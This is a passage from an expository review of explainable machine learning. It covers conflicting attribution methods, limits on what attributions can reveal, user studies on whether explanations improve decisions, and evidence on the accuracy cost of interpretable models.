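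The first toy lender shows that an explanation can score high and still miss much about the model. Suppose debt and late payments are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average risk is then 0.35 with debt and 0.15 without it, and the same holds for late payments. The best additive description of the risk is 0.05 + 0.2D + 0.2L, where D is debt and L is late payments.

| High debt (D) | Recent late payment (L) | Lender's risk | Additive description |
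|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The variance of the lender's risks is 0.0225 and the description's average squared error is 0.0025, so the description captures 89% of the variance. It also gives the right decision in all four cases. But it implies that debt always adds 0.20 to the risk, when debt adds 0.10 for people with no late payment and 0.30 for people with one. The missing 11% is this interaction between debt and late payments, which illustrates Rudin's point that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere.

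### Three scores for one refusal

For the refused applicant with both problems, three methods each gave the debt a different score, but each gave the late payment the same score as the debt.

| Method | Score for debt | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.20 | What is the debt's share of the 0.40 difference from a person with neither problem, averaged over both orders? |
| LIME | 0.26 | What slope for debt best fits the lender's risks, when copies closer to the applicant count more? |
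| Gradient | 0.30 | How fast does the risk change with debt at the applicant's present values? |

All three answers are correct. An applicant who wants to know what would happen if she paid off the debt needs 0.30. The gradient gives that figure here only because the risk rises in a straight line with debt when the late payment is held fixed.

Two methods can also assign different importance to the same features and both be correct. Molnar and colleagues trained a model to predict a number unrelated to any of its 20 features, and the model learned accidental patterns from its small training set. SHAP assigned importance to the features behind those patterns because the model used them. A method that shuffles each feature and measures the increase in error on new data assigned no importance to any feature, because none of them helped the model predict. A developer should therefore decide what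 she wants to know before choosing a method.

### What practitioners do when methods disagree

Most people who use these tools meet such conflicts. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 88% almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 84% had often seen them disagree. Nearly all said that values from different methods were not directly comparable, and they worried instead about differences such as which features came top, in what order, and whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

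The team then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets covering criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME's and SHAP's rankings of superpixels had a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad over individual pixels was only 0.001. Disagreement was about as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, or stronger.

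In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, another third were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP were better for tabular data. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules, such as a favourite method, five described no way of resolving them, and only two suggested measuring fidelity.

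These samples are small, but choosing explanations by intuition is a weakness, because an explanation that reveals a surprising fault in a model will look less plausible than one that misses it. A model's owner can also produce explanations that make the model look better than it is.

### Finding a fault that nobody expects

A spurious cue is something that predicts the answer in the training data without a real connection to it, like the snow behind the wolves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs to train networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed that the networks relied on each cue by adding it to other images, which switched the prediction to the class linked to that cue more than 85% of the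 time.

Heat maps usually marked the tag and the stripes when the image contained them, so a developer who already suspected the tag could check for it. But the maps often marked the tag for normal networks too, which would cause false alarms. For the hand X-rays, on a scale where 1 means identical, the maps' similarity to one marking only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty network and from 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal one. The maps did not reliably reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

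The team also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had not been told about possible cues, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. Explanations made these people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. Even among people who had been told about possible cues, the median fell below 3 with only one method, which tests whether a network responds to a concept the user names.

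Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain more information than people can see. They trained many normal and faulty networks on simple artificial shapes, and trained a classifier to use the networks' explanations to tell the two groups apart. On one dataset, it identified faulty networks from heat maps at least 98% of the time, even though many of the images lacked the cue. On another, it was right 72% to 83% of the time. They also criticised the similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues used, because it gave heat maps of pure noise nearly the same scores as ideal ones.

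The reply shows that the information is there, but it doesn't give developers a way to find an unknown cue. The classifier learned from networks that the researchers had deliberately trained to rely on the cue, so developers would already have to know the cue to build such a training set.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved a limit on what attributions can reveal. The limit applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction's difference from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, while LIME and the plain gradient are not complete.

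The theorem concerns questions about how a model behaves near one case, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the output. It makes two assumptions. First, the feature can take a continuous range of values near the case, and the baseline includes values outside the range the question is about. Second, the model could be any member of a family in which every possible behaviour near the case can be combined with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. The toy lender doesn't meet the first, because its two features can only be yes or no.

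Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the attribution cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing. For example, suppose two models score loan applications by income alone, the baseline income is zero, and the applicant earns $50,000. Both models give a score of 0.1 at zero and 0.3 at $50,000, but the first model's score is still rising at $50,000, while the second's peaked at $40,000 and is now falling. Because complete attributions must add up to the difference in output, income gets 0.20 in both models, even though a raise would help the applicant under the first and hurt her under the second.

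The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't prove that attributions fail on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. All these methods are reliable for linear models, and the gradient is also reliable for small enough changes to the input.

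Their remedy is to state the question exactly and then query the model. To find out whether a network uses a feature, for example, a developer can try random values of it within a chosen range and see whether the output changes. The developer must know a limit on how fast the output can change, because otherwise the values tried could miss a narrow spike. Suppose the output can change no faster than the feature, and the developer wants to detect a 1% change in output when the feature varies by up to 5%. According to their formula, five queries would detect it more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

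The number of queries rises steeply when several features vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the same test needs about 20,000 queries. The test also checks only cues that somebody already suspects, so it would confirm a suspected watermark but wouldn't find an unknown cue. By contrast, a single query answers the refused applicant's question about paying off her debt.

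## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

An explanation can describe a model's behavior perfectly and still not help the person reading it. A loan officer or doctor who gets advice from a model usually makes the final decision, so one practical test of an explanation is whether people decide better with it than with the advice alone. Researchers test this by giving people a task, varying what information they see about the model, and recording their decisions.

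### Trust and appropriate reliance

Trust is a belief that a system is dependable, while reliance is behaviour, such as accepting its advice. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Researchers call accepting wrong advice overreliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms.

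An explanation that increases trust can raise people's accuracy without making them better judges of the advice. Suppose loan officers make yes-or-no decisions on 100 applications, and the model's advice is right for 80 of them. Without explanations, the officers follow 70% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 90% of each, and their accuracy rises from 62% to 74%.

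| | Correct decisions when the advice is right (of 80) | Correct decisions when the advice is wrong (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| With explanations | 72 | 2 | 74 |

The officers' accuracy rises by 12 points, although they correct fewer of the model's errors than before. They would make even more correct decisions, 80 in total, if they always followed the model. An experiment in which the model was always right would show the improvement but miss the drop in corrected errors. A good experiment therefore includes cases where the model is wrong, reports the results for those cases separately, and compares people's overall accuracy with that of the model alone.

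A recent experiment found a similar but weaker pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The odds of a correct decision rose by about 16%, but according to the paper, this does not establish that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong.

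Experiments on explanations measure at least four outcomes:

- **Satisfaction:** whether people find the explanation clear and useful.
- **Prediction of the model:** whether they can say what the model will output for a new case.
- **Error detection:** whether they notice and correct the model's mistakes.
- **Joint accuracy:** whether the final decisions are more often right.

According to Gunning and Aha, DARPA's programme planned to measure all four. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on another. For example, Turek reports that radiologists who saw explanations could predict an algorithm's output better than they could tell whether a patient had a collapsed lung.

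### Transparent and opaque price models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people benefit from seeing how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The team registered its hypotheses in advance.

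The first experiment used apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Some of its 1,250 participants had a model with two features and others had one with eight. In each case, half saw the model's formula and half saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments, so differences in behaviour came almost entirely from the presentation. The simpler formula was

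price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the real price.

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at predicting the model's estimates, by about 0.9 standard deviations. (This figure and those in the table below are calculated from the paper's test statistics.) But on ten ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its formula. Following it more closely would have improved their accuracy, since participants' own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's.

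The formula's obvious fault is that it adds $350,000 for each extra bathroom, however small the apartment is. To exploit this fault, the team made up a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. People who could see a formula corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't.

| Experiment | Participants | Design | Effect of a visible formula on correcting the overestimate |
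|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse by about 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse by about 0.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning about the unusual apartments | Worse by about 0.4 without the warning, no difference with it |

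Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, a simple warning removed the harm, which supports this explanation. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting both the model's output and the prices.

These results are a problem for interpretable models as well as post-hoc explanations. A linear model with two features is about as transparent as a model can be, and no separate procedure explained it. But the team found the unusual apartments by reading the formula, and noted that this would have been harder with a black box. Transparency helped experts looking for faults in the model, even though it didn't help lay people pricing one apartment at a time. The experiments covered only one task and one kind of model, and professionals who use the same model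 every day might learn to spot its errors.

### LIME explanations added to advice

Many earlier studies had concluded that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in eight of them the model alone did better than people who had its help. In the New York price experiment, for instance, the average error was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone. In such a task, anything that makes people agree with the model more will look helpful, even though using the model alone would give better results.

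Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and some saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation was usually LIME's highlighting of the words that counted towards the recommended answer, or towards both answers. For the law school questions, it was a short argument prepared by one of the researchers. Participants were told after each answer whether it was right. On the reviews, the model was right 84% of the time, so a bonus for accuracy above 90% gave people a reason not to copy it.

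| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| People with the model's advice and confidence | 89% |
| People with advice, confidence and LIME's highlighting for the recommended answer | 88% |

People advised by the model did better than either people or the model alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve average accuracy on any of them. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. People could easily see most of the model's mistakes on that task, so they may have learned to be careful.

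The team also tried showing people reasons for a second answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the advice helps only if the person can work out the right answer.

On the beer reviews, 57% of people rated the model's help as useful when they saw only its confidence, compared with 70% when they also saw human-selected explanations, which covered both answers when the model was unsure. Ratings rose by similar amounts on the other tasks, but accuracy did not improve significantly on any task. A developer who relied on these ratings would have wrongly concluded that the explanations improved people's decisions.

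### DARPA's user studies

About 12,700 people took part in user studies for DARPA's explainable AI programme, 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision and the rest on their own, for example on Mechanical Turk. In their review, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) called user studies "still the gold standard" for judging explanations. The programme had also tried to build computational models of how people understand explanations, but this proved too difficult. The programme also dropped a plan to test every system on common problems, so the teams' results don't combine into one overall effect.

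Turek reports that users in the studies preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them. The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Turek says explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases, which conflicts with most of the results from the beer reviews, the law school questions and the apartments. The findings could both be true because the tasks and explanations were different, but Turek gives no effect sizes, and the published experiments are stronger evidence for the tasks they cover.

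Gunning and colleagues also concluded that different users need different explanations. A developer needs technical detail to fix a system, an end user needs help with a decision, and a regulator needs to know whether the decisions follow the rules. The researchers compared this to a doctor who must explain a diagnosis to a colleague, a patient or a review board. They thought systems that automatically adapt their explanations to many kinds of user were still far off.

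It is also unclear which differences between users matter. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) tested 288 people on loan approvals with AI advice. It found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people who enjoy demanding thinking and people who don't. The paper still recommends tailoring explanations to personality, although this result does little to support that recommendation.

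### Results across many experiments

Individual experiments disagree. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) is among those that report a benefit. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles that measured how often people chose the right answer in classification tasks. The comparison with unaided people included about 4,600 participants, and the comparison with people who had AI advice but no explanation included about 7,700.

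| Comparison | Improvement in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanations, against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations means that a typical person with explanations does better than about 54% of people with advice alone, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. This estimate may be too high, because the better studies found smaller improvements. Attributions improved accuracy by 0.11 standard deviations and similar cases by 0.07, while counterfactuals reduced it by 0.02, but the differences between these types could be due to chance. Most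 of the explanations were post-hoc, so Haag could not tell whether interpretable models would do better.

In a second meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people and AI together do worse on average than whichever is more accurate alone. The combination did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI alone. Adding explanations did not reliably change the result.

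### When explanations help

These results may be weak because participants rarely get to learn when the model is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies behind the second meta-analysis and found that only 10 told participants the correct answers as they went along. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero.

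None of the 74 studies varied feedback at random, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their participants outperformed the model, but they did just as well without explanations. Feedback is also hard to provide in some real settings. For example, a lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

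*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research showing that explanations stop people from accepting wrong advice only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For example, if an assistant says that a 60-page contract allows early cancellation and points to the clause, the reader can check the answer in a minute instead of reading the whole document.

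Attributions seldom make it easy to check whether a prediction is right. If SHAP shows that a predicted default depends mainly on the applicant's debt, the loan officer knows more about the model but still has to judge whether this person will repay. An attribution can save that work when it shows that the model relied on something plainly irrelevant, such as the snow in the background of a wolf photo. If the model makes a mistake using sensible features, the explanation may only make the mistake more convincing.

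There are ways to reduce overreliance besides explaining the model. *Show me the evidence* distinguishes methods that help people understand the system from methods that make them consider the evidence themselves. In the apartment experiments, the harm from a visible formula was absent when people saw a warning about an unusual apartment or made their own estimate first. Both measures direct attention to the case instead of the model, and they would work equally well with a black box.

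Explanations can also do harm when the advice is right. In an experiment with 160 people, *Don't Be Fooled* (2025) found that people given incorrect explanations with correct advice learned flawed reasoning, which made them worse at the task after the AI's help ended. A faithful explanation could have the same effect if the model reached the right answer for a bad reason and the user learned that reason.

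## What interpretability costs in accuracy

A lender has reason to explain a black box with LIME or SHAP only if the black box predicts better than the interpretable models available for the same task. If an interpretable model predicts equally well, the lender can use that instead. How much accuracy the lender would lose by using an interpretable model depends on the data and on which models count as interpretable.

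### Two parts of a model's error

Suppose a lender chooses from a large class of models, only some of which are interpretable. The best interpretable model may be less accurate on future applicants than the best model in the whole class, but it can't be more accurate, because the whole class includes it.

But the lender doesn't know which model is best for future applicants. It has only past records, and it picks the model that makes the fewest mistakes on them. The error of the model it ends up with has two parts:

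error of the trained model = lowest error of any model in the class + extra error from choosing with limited data

Choosing from a smaller class of models can raise the error of the best model in the class, but it usually lowers the error added by limited data, because fewer models can fit the past records by chance. For example, a lender's best possible black box might be wrong about 10% of new applicants and its best possible interpretable model about 11%. If limited data adds four percentage points to the black box's error rate and one to the interpretable model's, the lender gets 14% errors with the black box and 12% with the interpretable model.

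In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) began a formal study of whether requiring interpretability reduces accuracy in yes-or-no predictions. They didn't define interpretability, but treated the requirement as a restriction on the set of models from which training must pick the one with the lowest error. Whether there is a trade-off depends on whether this restriction increases error on new cases.

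A standard result in statistics shows how the amount of data matters. If a class contains N models and the lender has n records, then with 95% probability every model's error rate on the records is within

√( ln(40N) / 2n )

of its error rate on new applicants.

| Records | Limit for a class of 1,000 models | Limit for a class of a trillion models |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 12.5 points |
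| 100,000 | 0.7 points | 1.3 points |

The larger class carries much more risk for a lender with 1,000 records than for one with 100,000. These are worst-case limits, and large neural networks often do far better on new cases than the limits suggest. The formula explains how an interpretable model can be more accurate, but only a test on real data can show whether it is.

### From Breiman's two cultures to DARPA's graph

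The statistician Leo Breiman described the trade-off in an influential 2001 essay on the "two cultures" of statistics. One culture assumed that a simple process, such as a linear model, had produced the data, and estimated its parameters. The other treated the process as unknown and judged models by how well they predicted new data. Breiman wanted statisticians to make more use of the second approach, and he argued that accuracy generally requires more complex methods. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which he had developed, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

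DARPA's 2016 graph extended this kind of ranking to many families of models. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, and she uses the graph as her main example. The graph wasn't based on data, and neither axis has units. It looks like the result of running several algorithms on one fixed dataset, although analysts normally improve the data after seeing the first results. She also doubts that anyone would think it fair to compare CART, a 1984 decision tree algorithm, with a 2018 deep learning model. DARPA labelled the explainability axis "notional", so it didn't misreport an experiment, but the graph isn't evidence of a trade-off.

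Rudin's claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of debts and payments. She writes that neural networks and random forests often do no better on such data than logistic regression or short lists of rules, once an analyst has prepared the features well. She accepts that some high-stakes task might require a black box, but says she has not found such a task in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance.

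### The Rashomon set

Breiman's essay also contained the idea that Rudin uses to explain why accurate interpretable models should be common. He noticed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this into a definition. The Rashomon set contains every model that is almost as accurate as the best one on the training data:

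Rashomon set = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + θ }

- F is the class of models under consideration.
- f* is the model in F with the lowest training error.
- θ is the tolerance. If θ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best.

They argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. In one example, a class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. If 526 simple models were scattered through the class at random, the chance that at least one was good would be over 99%. If only 0.1% of the class were good, it would take 5,156 simple models to reach the same probability.

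Real simple models are not a random sample of complex ones, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. They also give a more realistic condition, that every complex model has a simple one close to it and similar models have similar errors. But their strongest guarantee depends on errors on all possible new cases, which nobody can measure, so a developer can't check in advance that it applies. They suggest an indirect sign instead. If several very different methods reach about the same accuracy, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a simple model is worth searching for.

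A large set of equally accurate models also makes it harder to learn about the data from an interpretable model, because the models can show different patterns. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compares several kinds of additive model trained to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. Race had almost no effect on the predicted risk in one model, but a strong effect in another that was only slightly less accurate. Each set of curves described its own model exactly, but neither was enough to determine whether the records themselves contained a racial bias.

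The model that showed no effect of race relied on a few strong features. Its prediction loss, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes most, was only 0.5% higher overall than that of a similar model that used all the features. For the 31 Asian defendants it was 6.5% higher. On census data about income, the loss was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the smallest racial group. Figures for groups this small are unreliable, and the simpler model did slightly better for the 11 Native American defendants. Even so, a developer who compares only overall accuracy could miss a larger increase in error for a minority.

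### Why data about people may favour simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that Rashomon sets are often large in lending, medicine and criminal justice because outcomes in these fields are noisy. Whether somebody falls ill or commits a crime depends partly on chance events that no feature records, such as whether they find a new job.

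If a model would be wrong in 10% of cases but chance reverses 20% of the outcomes, the model will be wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of cases. The variance of the errors is p(1 − p), where p is the error rate, so it rises from 0.09 to 0.19. With more variance, a model's error on past records predicts its error on new cases less reliably. An analyst who tests models on held-out records will find that the complex ones do worse on them than in training, and will switch to a simpler class. Good models then make up a larger share of the remaining choices.

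Experiments supported several of these steps. After noise was added to four real datasets, a standard tuning procedure selected shallower decision trees. On 19 datasets, simpler model classes contained a larger share of good models. Earlier work estimated that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong, so the amount of noise needed is realistic.

The argument for simple models is much weaker for recognising animals in photographs, because people seldom disagree about whether a picture shows a dog. It also doesn't imply that a simple model will match the best black box on every noisy dataset.

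### A price for each rule

CART builds a tree one question at a time. It chooses the question that helps most at that point, without checking whether a different combination would have worked better. The result can be far larger than necessary. Rudin proposes searching a whole class of rule-based models for the one that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where the size is the number of rules and λ is the price of each rule. With λ = 0.01, a list of three rules that is wrong in 20% of cases scores 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23. A fourth rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. In other words, the search will give up one point of training accuracy to drop one rule. This need not cost a point on new cases, where a shorter list may do just as well.

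The search is difficult because the number of possible lists is enormous. A program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) uses mathematical results to rule out large groups of lists without examining them. On the Broward County records, it took less than a minute to find the best list and prove that no other scored better:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
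2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. Rudin compares this list with COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs, but the two predict correctly at similar rates, both for people who were arrested again and for people who weren't.

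The comparison is good evidence that courts gain little accuracy from the extra inputs. It is weaker evidence about complex models, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it, so it is a black box only because it is secret. The wider comparisons she cites are more relevant to the trade-off. In those, standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well for many types of crime.

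The extra inputs can also reduce accuracy in practice. If people filling in a form with 130 questions have a 1% chance of getting each answer wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

Better search does not necessarily make decision trees more accurate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary trees, limited to six levels, with trees from a program that also searches for a provably optimal tree. The optimal trees were much smaller, but the ordinary ones were slightly more accurate, and the optimal search took about 100 times as long. This weakens one part of Rudin's complaint about DARPA's graph. CART's trees may be unnecessarily hard to read, but a modern replacement would not have moved decision trees much higher on the accuracy axis.

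### Faults that a readable model reveals

A well-known example is a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a third model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because the hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. A model that labelled them low-risk could have led doctors to send them home. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern from the same records, and nobody could tell what else it had learned. The researchers decided it was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, despite its lower AUC.

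In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a newer kind of additive model that could include interactions between selected pairs of features. Its AUC was about 0.86, slightly above a random forest's. The asthma effect appeared as a separate term, which an expert could remove or correct. In this case the newer method removed most of the apparent loss in accuracy from using an interpretable model. Reading the model also exposed a fault that a test on held-out records would have missed, because the held-out patients had received the same treatment.

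Chang and colleagues describe another fault, in records from intensive care. One feature measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Doctors often don't measure it in healthier patients, and somebody had filled the gaps with the average, 332. In one type of additive model, the curve for this feature showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332. A type limited to smooth curves could not show the drop, and it underestimated the risk for other patients with values near 332. So even an interpretable model can hide a fault if its form is too restrictive to represent it.

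Rudin concludes that interpretability can raise accuracy over the course of a project by helping researchers fix the data for later models. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and abandon false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did, although she gives no figure for the improvement. The most accurate models they found were sparse, with few features.

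When DARPA's programme ended in 2021, its managers reported some evidence that training a system to produce explanations could improve its predictions, although they had assumed a tension between accuracy and explainability. They suggested that explanations give the system extra information to learn from, but they didn't expect this to work in every case. Such systems may still be black boxes, so the finding doesn't show that models people can follow are more accurate.

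### Comparisons on tables of data

Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off more directly by comparing seven types of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned each model's settings, in a total of 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. Billa and colleagues call this strong evidence against the trade-off, but point out that the comparison left out other kinds of interpretable model and used a narrow selection of datasets.

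One of the most accurate additive models is the Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM. It builds each feature's curve from many small decision trees and can add a limited number of interactions between pairs of features. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, reproduce these AUC figures for EBM, two black boxes and logistic regression:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | EBM |
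|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

EBM matched or beat both black boxes on all three. The figures come from the documentation of the software package that includes EBM, so they may favour it. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison, an additive model had a slightly lower average AUC than the black boxes.

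The loss of accuracy was also small on a national dataset. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) used school grades to predict which Danish students would complete their degrees.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Transformer (the type of network used in language models) | 0.696 |
| Logistic regression | 0.685 |
| Boosted trees | 0.685 |
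| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | 0.674 |
| Grade average and study programme only | 0.646 |

Switching from the grade average to logistic regression improved the AUC by about 0.04, and switching from that to the transformer added another 0.011. The second gain means that among 1,000 pairs of students in which one finished and the other didn't, the transformer would put about 11 more pairs in the right order than logistic regression. That difference is several times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, and it might matter to a university that has to reject thousands of applicants. The LSTM did worse than logistic regression, so a more complex model doesn't guarantee a better result, even with a large dataset.

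The measured loss of accuracy also depends on which interpretable model a researcher uses. Billa and colleagues tested nine interpretable methods for predicting quantities on 137 datasets, and seven for yes-or-no predictions on another 79. They included no black boxes, so their results can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model, but they do show how much interpretable models differ. EBM did best at predicting quantities, and linear models were among the worst. A study that uses linear regression to represent all interpretable models will therefore tend to exaggerate the trade-off.

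For yes-or-no predictions, EBM was only slightly ahead, and most of the other methods performed similarly. The researchers could not predict which method would perform best from a dataset's size, balance or other measurable properties. A developer therefore has to try several, which takes time because the more flexible methods needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as the simple ones.

These comparisons count a model as interpretable because of its form. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over whether accuracy and explainability are inversely related or whether this is uncommon in practice. Bell and colleagues (2022) questioned the assumption, shared by both sides, that a model's form makes it interpretable. In two public-policy settings, they measured how well people understood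 different models, for example by asking them to anticipate a model's output or identify its most important feature. People could understand black boxes as well as they understood supposedly interpretable models, and there was no direct trade-off with accuracy. Extra information about a model sometimes seemed to confuse people, as it did in the apartment-price experiments. If a short formula doesn't help the people who use it, even a small loss of accuracy is hard to justify on their behalf, although the formula may still help an expert check the model for faults.

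### Tabular foundation models

Newer black boxes, such as tabular foundation models, have made the trade-off more visible on tabular data. These models are neural networks already trained on a great many tables. A user gives one a new table of cases with known outcomes, and it predicts the outcomes of other cases without further training.

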